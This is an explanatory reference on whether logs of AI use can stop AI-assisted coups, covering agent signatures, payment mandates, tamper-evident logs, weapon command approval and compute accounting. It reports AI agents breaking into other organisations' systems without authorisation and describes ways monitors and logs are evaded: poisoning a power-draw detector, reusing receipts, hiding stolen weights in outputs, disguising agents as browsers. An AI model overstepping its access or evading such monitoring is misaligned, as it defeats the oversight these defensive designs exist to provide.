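Companies that make DNA from sequences customers send them use a more precise version of this check. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is legitimate. A sequence copied from a scientific paper is as dangerous as the same sequence from an AI model, so the companies don't need to know where a sequence came from to screen it.

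Knowing where a sequence was designed would be more useful to the supplier if AI could design harmful sequences unlike anything in the databases, because comparing orders against those databases would no longer be enough. The supplier could ask every customer for a receipt from a logged design tool, which would be easier than requiring one for every letter or memo because orders already arrive with paperwork. But biologists use many design tools, some on their own computers, and a customer could get a receipt by pasting an unlogged design into a logged tool. The tool's operator would then at least have a copy of the sequence.

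Suppliers can refuse only customers who need them. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser doesn't have to order DNA. A company that makes its own parts, like the one in Forethought's scenario that builds drones in its own automated factories, doesn't have to order them either.

### How automation removes people who could refuse

Loyal AI systems that replace soldiers, officials and employees also remove people who could refuse. Forethought points out that strikes lose their force if machines do the work. After a coup, the leader could replace the people who had helped him.

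In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems into every part of the executive branch and wants them to put his directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Some officials resign in protest, but he goes ahead, and their resignations leave him with fewer people to replace.

Automating part of an army may be enough for a coup. Suppose the plotter needs six of the army's ten units, and each human commander has an independent 20% chance of joining. The chance that at least six join is about 0.6%. If five of the units are robots that obey the plotter, he needs only one of the five remaining commanders, and the chance that at least one joins is 67%. These figures are only an illustration, because real commanders watch each other and so don't decide independently. On Singh's account, this would help the plotter further, because the commanders would see half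 the army already moving.

AI systems can also refuse orders if someone builds them to. Forethought recommends that military AI follow the law and reject orders to assist a coup. It says today's military AI is designed only to follow instructions, leaving human operators responsible for staying within the law. A machine could check log receipts more reliably than a soldier, but only if the person who configures it wants it to.

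### Will rulers still need many people?

In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), Arendt thought that rulers would always need supporters unless they had an army of robots, which might allow one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased. She cited a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still consist mainly of people, which is a reason for caution about similar new forecasts.

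Orbach gives a different reason to expect plotters to need wide support. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels captured a major television station and broadcast to the nation, much as Singh would have advised. President Erdoğan answered through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach argues that plotters in a country with so many channels cannot silence the other side and will have to win allies in the media beforehand. He thinks Turkey is a reason to reconsider Singh's conclusion that civilians and street protests rarely matter.

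Both arguments weaken as machines take over more of the work. Crowds stopped the tanks partly because the crews were reluctant to kill people or feared the consequences. Autonomous tanks wouldn't stop for either reason unless their makers had designed them to. Forethought accepts that full automation won't happen overnight and that militaries will be cautious, but it expects competition between countries to push them towards it.

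A ruler may need many people and still face little risk of refusal. The staff of power stations, ports and hospitals could bring down a new government by staying home together. But each of them has to decide alone, and if Singh is right, most will go to work unless they expect the others to stay home. Logs of AI use could change those expectations only if someone published their contents, for example a plan to replace the staff with machines.

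## Can websites, banks and machines refuse an AI agent whose use is unlogged?

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, that let it act as well as write. It can take many of the steps that a person would otherwise have to take to carry out a model's written plan. Most of these steps have to reach somebody else's computer, which can accept or refuse them, so they have a relying party, unlike a text that its user reads in private.

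Suppose the party official has the details of 300 supporters who are willing to join before the leadership vote, and an agent submits 300 membership forms on the party's website. To refuse them, the website's owner would first need some way to tell that an agent sent them and that the agent's use was not logged.

### How a website checks a signed request

Browsers and agents fetch pages and submit forms by sending HTTP requests. Each request normally includes a line called the user agent that names the software, but any program can copy another's name. Sites also check the network address a request comes from, though cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers.

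A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth adds a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

1. The company behind an agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file on its own domain.
2. When the agent makes a request, its software signs selected parts of it. These must include the name of the website and the address of the key file, along with the times when the signature was made and when it expires.
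3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the key file.
4. The website fetches the key file, unless it has a recent copy, and verifies the signature.
5. The result is "verified", "invalid" or "unverified", which means that the site could not get enough information to decide. The site's owner chooses what to do in each case.

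A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. If the address belongs to a well-known company, the site can reasonably infer who operates the agent. But the protocol is for honest services that want sites to recognise them, so it does not stop an operator with a bad reputation from switching to a new address.

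The signature may not cover the action. If it covers only the required parts, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different page request or form on the same site until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign a fingerprint of the form's contents, but the draft does not require this because most automated traffic only fetches pages. If the agent signed only the required parts, the party could tell which service's key had signed for its website, but could not prove which names the agent had submitted.

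None of this depends on how the model ran, so a company could keep no log of its model's use and still sign every request correctly.

### Which agents sign, and what happens to the others

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in early 2026. The group adopted the draft as its own on 1 September, according to the document history of IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Companies have started to use it before it is final:

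- Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages at a user's request. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*, Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and user-agent names for now.
- Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed the signatures and found that few requests carried one, as Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports.
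- Fingerprint's *Detectable Bots Directory*, a commercial list, marks several agent products as "Signed", including Anchor Browser and AGI Agent. It marks large crawlers such as Bingbot and Applebot as "Verified" instead.

Unsigned traffic is still normal, so a site can infer little from a missing signature. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Testing New Bot Authorization Standard* warns that site owners who rely on signatures alone could block legitimate visitors. Meunier and Major write that a site which sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender". Their draft lets each site decide how to treat unsigned requests.

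Companies that filter traffic for many websites let their customers decide how to treat an AI agent. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a service that verifies the signature on an agent's request before the request reaches the customer's server. The customer can then allow, delay, challenge or block the agent.

Cloudflare announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that from 15 September it would block agents by default on pages with advertisements, for domains that newly join its service. It would also block crawlers that collect training data, but not search crawlers. The rule depends on the kind of traffic, so a signature is not enough to get an agent through, and may even make the agent easier to classify and block.

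A signature identifies a service that many people may share. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* contrasts an agent that a user asks to book a flight with crawlers that work for a single company. A coded label called a Hashed User ID now partly solves this problem by letting websites act against one account behind a shared agent. With such a label, the party's website could block the official's account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF but has not named its members.

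### How a merchant or bank checks an agent's authority

A website may only need to identify the service calling it, but a shop or a bank also needs to know that the customer agreed to pay. PayPal, Google and Amazon have all launched protocols for purchases by agents, according to *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026).

The September 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed statements called mandates. If the customer is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs its contents and price. The customer approves the basket on a trusted device, which adds the customer's signature. If the customer will be away, they sign limits in advance, such as two concert tickets for up to £150 each. A separate mandate shows the payment network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

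A bank that checks these signatures can tell that the holder of the customer's key authorised a purchase within certain limits, but not which model chose the tickets or whether a log recorded that choice. An unlogged agent with a valid mandate would pass this check.

Banks are nevertheless better placed than most websites to demand proof of logging. They already approve or decline each card payment, they often bear the cost of fraud, and a rule from one card network would reach very many shops. A network could refuse any agent's mandate that lacked a log receipt. However, an agent that types a card number into an ordinary checkout page looks like a human customer. If the bank asks the customer to confirm the payment by phone, the answer shows only that the customer approved it, and an official who wants the agent to succeed will approve.

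### Records of what an agent did

Several research prototypes keep tamper-evident records of agents' actions. They could supply the receipt that a website or bank might demand.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that records eight kinds of information about each action an agent takes, including what the model proposed, who or what approved it, which command ran and which other agent asked for it. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one. After every 100 entries, the software builds a Merkle tree and publishes a fingerprint derived from its root on a public blockchain, so the operator cannot later substitute a different history. In tests on artificial data, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to present a second version of the log.

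The recorder is meant for resolving disputes after the event, and nobody has to consult it before an action takes effect. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for a complete record. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and if the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working. CORDE, by contrast, holds outgoing data until a log confirms an entry.

The *Right to History* prototype, called PunkGo, gives each agent a list of what it may change and rejects anything outside it. In one test, PunkGo received 20 actions, recorded the 15 that were within bounds and rejected the other five. It does not log out-of-bounds actions, so its log would not show that an agent had been testing its limits.

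PunkGo can also pause chosen actions until a person approves or rejects them, and it logs both the request and the answer. But agents run commands outside PunkGo and then report the results, which PunkGo records without checking them. A rejection at that point cannot undo the command. PunkGo also runs on the user's own computer, and a user with full control of the machine can stop it and rebuild the log. It protects people who want to know what their agents did, but the official wants no record and could choose not to install it.

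*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) packages a whole agent run into a sealed file that an auditor can examine later. Anyone who controls the signing key can seal a false record, and no later check would reveal it.

The system in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* comes closest to what a website would need, because it issues a signed receipt for each policy decision that shows whether the record was already in permanent storage. Waiting for permanent storage raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. The receipt does not prove that a model ran, and it can't reveal calls that bypass the system.

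| Prototype | Other measurements | Who could refuse an agent without a record |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | About 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes per entry; blockchain fees of about $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap network, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself | Nobody; the record helps to settle disputes |
| *Right to History* | Up to 1.3 milliseconds per action at the median; about 400 actions a second; a proof of 448 bytes in a log of 10,000 entries | Nobody outside the user's computer |
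| *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* | 97 milliseconds to build and sign a batch of 100,000 records | The program that made the request, if its author makes it wait for a receipt |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Captured every expected model call and tool call of one common type, but about 65% of all the evidence that the ten test scenarios called for | An auditor, after the run |

These delays are short compared with the time a model takes to decide on an action, so speed is not the main obstacle, at least for one agent at a time. The measurements come from prototypes, often on a single computer, and a shared log for millions of agents would be much larger. In a test with 314 machines, NovaFabric's intake lost no records but handled at most about 62 requests a second.

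### What a website would need to demand a logging receipt

Web Bot Auth already contains a possible starting point. A site can answer an unsigned request with an error and ask for a signature, and an agent can sign extra information that the site requests. A logging receipt could be part of that information. The party's website might use it as follows:

1. Before submitting a form, the agent's software sends a log the fingerprint of the exact request and an identifier for the model run that produced it.
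2. The log stores the entry permanently and returns a receipt, which is its signature on the fingerprint and the time.
3. The agent attaches the receipt to the request and signs both, including the form's contents.
4. The website verifies the two signatures, confirms that the receipt matches this form, and checks that the log is on its list of recognised logs.
5. If any check fails, the website refuses the form.

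The log in this sketch relies on the software's own report of where a request came from, so an operator could log a harmless run of one model and attach the receipt to a form that another model filled in. To prevent this, the model and the software that sends its requests would have to run inside sealed hardware that signs only requests made there. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose something similar for the software that passes on an agent's commands, but have not built it.

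Website owners also have little reason to ask for a receipt showing that an agent's use was logged. They want to stop overload, fraud and copying, and a log entry in somebody else's system helps only indirectly. A shop that insisted on receipts would lose sales to shops that didn't. Google could impose logging on certificate authorities because a large share of the public reached websites through its browser. Cloudflare and Akamai are in a somewhat similar position because they handle traffic between agents and many websites. Either could require receipts by default, but it would need a reason that its customers share or a law that obliges it.

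A technical requirement could also carry legal weight. Srinivasan explains that since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, liability under the main American law on computer misuse has depended on whether someone got past a technical barrier, not on whether they broke a site's written rules. A company that forged receipts would therefore take a greater legal risk than one that ignored a notice. That risk might deter a commercial agent provider, but it would probably matter less to someone already planning to seize power.

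Receipts would also create a privacy problem. Meunier and Major advise against keys that identify an individual, because sites could use them to track that person. A log that receives a fingerprint and a run identifier for every request could link one user's visits across many sites, even if it never receives the contents.

The hardest problem is that people visit websites too, and they have no model run to log. Recognition, one of the four conditions for refusing unlogged items, fails here, as it does for text. A site could demand receipts on an interface reserved for agents, because every legitimate user there could get one. The party might offer such an interface to branches that submit many forms at once, but if its public form stays open to people, the official's agent can use that.

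### People, borrowed logins and break-ins

The official can also have people submit the forms instead of the agent, using a list that an unlogged model prepared. The website will then receive forms only from people. At three minutes each, 300 forms take one person 15 hours, or five volunteers three hours. A rule against unlogged agents would slow the official down and might lead them to involve helpers who could reveal the plan. The rule would matter more for a plan that needed 300,000 forms, which would take 15,000 hours to type.

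An agent can work inside the official's own browser, using the official's login and network address. To the website, its activity then looks like that of a member who has signed in correctly. According to Srinivasan, Amazon's main complaint in its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is that the company's Comet browser identifies itself as ordinary Chrome rather than as an AI agent. Sites can look for unnaturally fast typing or other signs of automation, but this evidence is statistical, and a careful operator can slow the agent down.

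A relying party cannot refuse an agent that breaks in through a flaw, because the flaw bypasses its checks, including any check for a signature or receipt. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. A rule at those organisations requiring logged use would not have kept the agents out. The agents' operators could have stopped them, as could any network that carried the traffic and could recognise it.

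### Commands to autonomous weapons

Designers have armed drones and robots authenticate each command they receive by radio, because an enemy could otherwise take control of them. The sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and a counter or timestamp so that a recorded command can't be reused. The machine ignores any command that fails these checks.

A valid code shows that somebody with the right key sent the command, but not that the command is lawful. American nuclear forces already treat these as separate questions. Only the president can order a launch, and the officers who receive the order confirm that it is genuine. At least two of them must act together to carry it out, which protects against a rogue officer but not a reckless president.

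Some proposals for preventing coups would require several officials to approve certain orders before a weapon accepts them. By contrast, a 2023 US Defense Department directive required several senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, but not to review each later order.

A weapon can enforce joint approval by storing the public keys of n officials and requiring signatures from at least k of them. If each official independently goes along with an illegal order with probability p, the chance that it passes is

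P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i officials from n. With p at 30%, an order that needs one particular official passes 30% of the time. If it needs three of five, it passes 16% of the time, and if it needs all five, 0.2%. The stricter rule also blocks lawful orders. If each official is available 90% of the time, three of five will be available in 99% of emergencies, but all five in only 59%.

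These invented figures depend on who chooses the officials. A leader who appoints five loyalists might raise p to 90%, and the three-of-five rule would then let 99% of illegal orders through.

An army could add a logging receipt to this check more easily than a website could. It controls every legitimate source of commands, so it can send every order through a log, whether a person or an AI model prepared it. A missing receipt would then be a good reason to refuse an order, as it is for a public certificate. The sender could attach the receipt to the order, as certificate authorities embed receipts in certificates, so the weapon would not need to contact the log in battle.

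Such a receipt would prove that the order had been logged. To show that the AI use behind it was logged too, the army would have to accept orders only from planning and targeting systems that write to the log. An officer could still copy a target from an unlogged model into one of those systems. The log would then show who entered the target, which might be enough to hold that officer responsible.

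Whoever can change the weapon's software, its stored keys and its list of recognised logs would control the check. For certificates, browser makers have that power, and most of them are independent of the authority that issued a given certificate. In an army, the same head of state may command the officials who approve orders, the office that runs the log and the technicians who update the weapons. To constrain that person, a legislature or court would need to hold some of the keys, and any change to the keys would need the same joint approval as an order. Even then, the check would cover only the weapons that have it, and the leader could turn to older weapons or to human soldiers, who check a commander's authority rather than a log.

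Commanders will also want an override in case an enemy kills or cuts off the officials. If one person can use it, that person gains the power that joint approval was meant to divide. Adding a delay, or allowing only defensive actions, makes the override less useful both to a plotter and to an army under surprise attack.

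## What does a log achieve if nobody refuses unlogged use?

A log of AI use still records people who make no effort to avoid being logged, and reviewers can act on what they find. It can also deter people who would like to avoid being logged, if they expect somebody to notice the missing entries. But the log doesn't show what was left out, so noticing an omission takes evidence from somewhere else.

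### Integrity and completeness

As with certificates, a Merkle tree lets people detect changed or deleted log entries, but not uses that were never logged.

Suppose a company's model answers 1,001 requests in a day, and an engineer keeps one out of the log. The log's tree then covers only the other 1,000. Each of these entries has a valid proof of inclusion, and tomorrow's log will have a valid proof that it extends today's. An auditor who verifies every proof finds nothing wrong, because an honest company that received only those 1,000 requests would have produced the same tree. Numbering the entries does not help, since the missing request never gets a number.

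In *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, Dowling, Günther and colleagues prove that a log operator cannot fake the proofs that Certificate Transparency uses, assuming that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. They also prove that someone monitoring the log cannot frame an honest operator for leaving out an entry it included, as long as nobody can forge the log's signature. These guarantees cover only entries that reached the log or that the operator promised to include. Dowling and colleagues leave out threats "where an entity fails to act", such as a certificate authority that never submits a certificate.

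A receipt can expose a log operator's failure to add a promised entry, but a person who wants to keep a model run secret never asks for a receipt.

A tamper-proof log of AI use shows that nobody altered the recorded uses, but it cannot reveal a use that was never logged. A shop's till roll has the same limit, so the owner counts the stock to find sales that the cashier never rang up. Finding unlogged AI use requires a similar count from a source that the log's keeper does not control.

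### What an outside count would involve

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against a thief who controls a company's AI servers and wants to steal a model's weights. The thief could hide the weights, piece by piece, in ordinary-looking answers to an accomplice who poses as a customer. The defence relies on the seed, a starting number that determines the model's random word choices. If nobody tampered with an answer, rerunning the model with the same prompt and seed produces almost the same text.

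1. A gateway between the AI servers and the outside world logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks logged answers at random and recomputes what the model should have written.
3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much from the recomputed ones.

Only about 2% of tokens in the experiments could legitimately have come out differently, which leaves a thief little room to hide anything.

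Random checks find dishonest entries efficiently. If a share f of the entries is dishonest, n random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 1%, 460 checks are enough for a 99% chance. The number hardly depends on the size of the log, so a company with millions of entries needs about as many checks as one with 50,000.

This calculation applies only to logged requests. If a company leaves 1% of its requests out of the log, neither 460 checks nor a check of every entry will find them. Rinberg and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a secure log records every message, that the gateway is the only way out, and that no answer leaves without a matching prompt. They acknowledge that an attacker could escape detection by sending answers out unlogged, or by logging the answer an honest model would have given and sending a different one.

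These assumptions suit a company that wants to protect its weights, because it has every reason to run the log honestly. In a power grab, the person who gives the company its orders may have something to hide, so the assumptions fit much less well.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logging system for parties that do not trust each other, such as two countries with a treaty on AI. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world compute fingerprints of all the traffic and send only the fingerprints to an inspector, while the operator has to keep the traffic itself. The inspector later picks fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for checks in a secure facility. The operator can't invent innocent data at that point, because it would not match the fingerprints.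 If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

An inspector could compare such a record with a log of AI use to find any answer that left the building without a log entry. But the device is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also assumes that inspectors physically monitor the building so that no data leaves by another route. It covers only the cables to the outside world, so it directly prevents the secret export of results but not secret computation.

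Defences of this kind protect weights better than plans because weights are far larger. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their method would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. That rate still allows up to 5 gigabytes a day, enough for 500,000 copies of a 10-kilobyte plan. An executive inside the building can also read the plan on a screen without using the cable.

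### Counting computation

Another approach is "compute accounting", described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities and lets inspectors verify it. The operator then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to have allowed a violation.

Accounting for chip-hours works best for detecting large violations. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which supply 240,000 chip-hours a day, and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The remaining 2,400 chip-hours would contribute very little to training a leading model, but they could produce 2,400 strategic plans a day if each plan took one chip-hour. These figures are invented, but training a leading model does take far more computing than writing a plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)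 restricts its study of such methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Sensors have the same limitation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to permitted work (answering prompts or sitting idle). It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

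Answering prompts was permitted work, so the test did not look for unlogged prompts. An unlogged prompt is the same kind of work as a logged one, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a current sensor could tell them apart. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead derives an upper bound on the amount of secret computation that could go undetected in a record of power use. Such a bound would expose an unlogged plan only if it were extremely tight.

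Kimpson's experiment also shows how a check can fail unnoticed. If the operator secretly ran training while the inspector recorded examples of permitted work, the detector learned to treat that training as permitted. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work was enough to hide one form of secret training completely, and the monitor raised no alarm.

Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with work that should set it off, although this test exposed only some of the faults he created. An auditor could similarly test a log by sending requests through every known route and checking that the log records each one. This would find a route that nobody had connected to the log, but not an engineer who leaves out one chosen request and logs everything else.

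### A model of the choice to log

The following model is this reference's own and uses invented numbers. It describes a person who wants to misuse an AI model and can choose whether the use is logged.

- V is the value of the use to that person.
- r is the share of V that refusal takes away if the use is unlogged.
- q is the chance that reviewers act on a logged use.
- p is the chance that somebody discovers an omission.
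- L is the loss that the person suffers if either happens.

The average payoff is V − qL for logged use and V(1 − r) − pL for unlogged use. With V = 100, L = 200 and q = 0.5, the average payoff of logged use is 100 − 0.5 × 200 = 0. The table gives the average payoff of unlogged use for different values of r and p.

| Share lost to refusal (r) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
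| 0.3 | 50 | 10 | −30 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −40 | −80 |
| 1 | −20 | −60 | −100 |

The column for p = 0.1 covers cases where people rarely discover omissions. If nobody refuses unlogged use (r = 0), leaving the use out of the log yields 80, compared with 0 for logging it. A plan that its user reads in private belongs in this row. If refusal removes 30% of the value, perhaps because some websites turn away unlogged agents, unlogged use still yields 50. The two choices yield the same only when r reaches 0.8. At r = 1, roughly the position of an unlogged false certificate in an up-to-date browser, unlogged use yields −20.

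In general, the person does at least as well by logging when

rV ≥ (q − p)L

The left side is what someone loses through refusal by staying out of the log, and the right side is the extra risk of being in it. Detection and refusal can substitute for each other. With these numbers, raising p by 0.1 has the same effect as raising r by 0.2. No refusal is needed if p is at least as high as q, meaning that people discover omissions at least as often as reviewers act on logged misuse.

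In the formula, better review of logs raises q, which makes logged misuse less attractive but also gives people a stronger reason to keep misuse out of the log. If reviewers ignored the log entirely, q would be 0, and nobody would need to avoid the log, but it would not deter anyone either. One solution is to punish omission more heavily than the misuse itself. If the penalty for leaving a use out were 1,000 instead of 200, a 10% chance of discovery would reduce the payoff of unlogged use to 0, even if nobody refused it.

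The model leaves out several things that matter in a power grab:

- A successful plotter may escape punishment. If L falls to 50 because the plotter expects to control the courts, logged use pays 75 and unlogged use pays 95 when r is 0 and p is 0.1. The log then deters neither.
- The plotter may be able to choose p and q by appointing the reviewers.
- A plot may need many uses. If each of ten unlogged uses has an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance that somebody discovers at least one is 65%. If one loyal engineer switches off the log for all ten, the risks are no longer independent.
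- People can split their use by logging harmless questions and hiding the rest, which makes the log look busy and normal.
- Logging also costs honest users some time and privacy, and the formula counts only the gains and losses of somebody with bad intentions.

### Certificate logs before browsers required them

Certificate logs helped people find improper certificates before browsers generally refused unlogged ones. According to Dowling and colleagues, Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, issued certificates for two Google subdomains on 14 September 2015 without a request from Google. Google employees had found them by 17 September, and immediate revocation limited the exposure to three days. In the DigiNotar case, before logs existed, an intruder obtained a false Google certificate in July 2011, and nobody detected the attacks until 28 August.

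Dowling and colleagues also describe how Facebook's security team found two certificates, covering several Facebook subdomains, that broke the company's security policies. The certificate authority revoked both within hours, before they had gone into use on Facebook's live systems.

Chrome did not require receipts for ordinary certificates until April 2018, so these cases are the best evidence that a log can be useful without general refusal. But in 2015 Chrome already required receipts for certificates with the most thorough identity checks, so if the Thawte certificates were of that kind, the authority had a reason to log them. The known cases are also only those that reached a log. They show that logs catch mistakes and careless insiders, but not how many false certificates, if any, attackers kept out of the logs at that time.

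A log of AI use would also catch some careless people, but its reviewers would have a harder job. Google could recognise the Thawte certificates at once because it knew which certificates it had ordered. A legal memo in a company's AI log has no owner who can check it this way, so a reviewer has to judge whether it belongs to ordinary research or to a plot. Forethought points out that some misuse resembles lawful activity such as lobbying, and that a pattern may become visible only over many sessions.

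Suppose a company's staff hold a million sessions with its models in a month, and ten of those sessions are part of a plot. An automatic filter that catches 90% of the plot's sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag nine sessions from the plot and about 10,000 innocent ones. Forethought suggests recording each user's role and duties along with the activity, which could help reviewers discard most of the false alarms. For example, a question about emergency powers is normal from a company's lawyer but odd from the person who runs its data centres.

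An authority can revoke a false certificate before an attacker uses it, but nobody can revoke advice that a person has already read, although reviewers can warn its likely targets.

### The case for logging anyway

Forethought recommends that developers log their internal use of AI and review the logs for signs of attempts to get around security or insert a secret loyalty. Models should refuse to help with such attempts, but refusals can fail, and a model that sees one session at a time may miss a plot spread over many sessions. Reviewing the logs later gives the company a second chance to notice these attempts.

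Forethought suggests more broadly that many people who would try to seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. A company that makes it hard to end up in that position by accident might therefore prevent most attempts, even though a determined leader could remove the safeguards.

This is a judgement about human motives, and Forethought offers no data on how many usurpers are opportunists. It also fits limits on who can use a powerful model better than it fits logs, because a log leaves the opportunity in place and only adds a risk. Even so, a log that is on by default forces an opportunist to make a deliberate decision early. An executive who idly asks a model how he might take control of the board leaves a record of the question. To avoid that, he has to ask somebody to turn the log off before he has decided on anything, and that person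 may wonder why.

Records also help auditors check a model for secret loyalties. Forethought wants these auditors to see the model's training data, the code that produced it and the history of changes to that code. Logs of the instructions that staff gave to AI systems during development would help explain why suspicious data exists. Even an incomplete log is useful, because an insider who hides one instruction must make the remaining records consistent with each other. If an entry refers to a missing result, the auditor can start by investigating that.

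A log can also make a whistleblower more credible. Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that the chief executive's office used an unrestricted model on the night of 3 March. Without a log, it is her word against the company's. If the company has claimed that its log is complete, the regulator can use her report as an outside check and look for the session. If the session is missing, and another employee or electricity records confirm that the model was running, the missing entry becomes evidence against the company.

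Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, whereas violators will probably be able to circumvent chip-based methods and network devices until much more research is done. They add that it is unclear how well whistleblowing works, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. Replacing staff with AI systems would leave fewer possible whistleblowers. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup, though a leader who controls the configuration could remove that feature too.

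### Leaders who control the log

The main objection is that the people who most need constraining may also run the log, and could then decide what goes in, who reads it and whether it is kept.

Sending a log's signed roots to outsiders solves part of this problem. According to Trillian's documentation, entries are tamper-evident only if somebody outside the log's own security domain can obtain the signed root that covers them. A company that holds the only copies of its log and roots could rebuild the whole tree with altered entries, and every proof would still work. If it has to send each day's root to a regulator, a court and a rival company, it can't alter past entries without contradicting copies it doesn't control. A leader who takes office later couldn't quietly change those records either.

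Outside copies of the daily root do not reveal omissions, because a root that never covered an entry is still valid. They do reveal some interference, such as switching off the log, because everyone who expects the root can tell when it stops arriving. A careful leader would therefore leave out individual requests instead of switching off the log.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it gives reasons to expect some to survive. A government cannot change the terms of a supplier's contract on its own. Removing transparency would harm other powerful people, who might resist. And a leader will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that takes little of researchers' time. These arguments are strongest while those other people still have power and weaken as the leader replaces them, so a log would be most useful if it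 exposed a plot early.

A log can also strengthen a leader, because a head of state who can read it learns which officials have been researching impeachment. If his own use is exempt, the log increases his advantage over his opponents. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and they suggest limiting it to very large projects and using methods that keep the contents confidential. A log of individual requests would have to cover much smaller uses, so it would need stricter rules on who may open an entry and how many people must agree.

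A log can also give false reassurance. Legislators who hear that a company logs all its AI use in a tamper-evident system may conclude that no secret use has taken place, though the log cannot show this. They might then ask fewer questions than they would about a company with no log.

### Refusing before the output exists

Whoever supplies something the user needs could instead refuse before there is any output. A company that runs a model on its servers can withhold an answer until the log entry is confirmed, much as CORDE holds back outgoing data. Whoever holds a model's weights can refuse to share copies that would run without such a check. A chip maker can refuse to sell to operators that will not accept monitoring, and a government can make logging a condition of a contract or licence. Moving the decision from recipient to supplier removes the problem of recognition, because the company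 running the model knows when it is producing a text, while a recipient has to guess whether a model wrote it.

A supplier can refuse unlogged use only if it is independent of the user. It isn't independent when the user is a developer's chief executive, a government that runs its own models or anyone with downloaded weights. For developers, Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission for access to models without guardrails, making those models available only through an interface that logs their use, or not training them at all. Requiring several people's permission allows them to refuse each other, but it works only if no one person can dismiss or replace the rest.

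### What developers report about internal use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies generally use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April.

Delaney and colleagues find that three sets of rules cover internal use to some degree. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly identical wording, require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must follow the plans they describe, but the laws set no minimum standard for them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models,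 which applies only to companies that have signed it, calls for protection against insider threats and a description of how a company uses each model to develop or test others.

Because these rules leave developers so much freedom, Delaney and colleagues propose a common format for the reports. The part on insider threats would state how many people have each level of access, what monitoring and logging the developer uses, and how many security violations it has recorded. Developers would give this part to regulators in confidence, since publishing details of the safeguards could help a malicious insider. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations on insider threats go further than current company practice.

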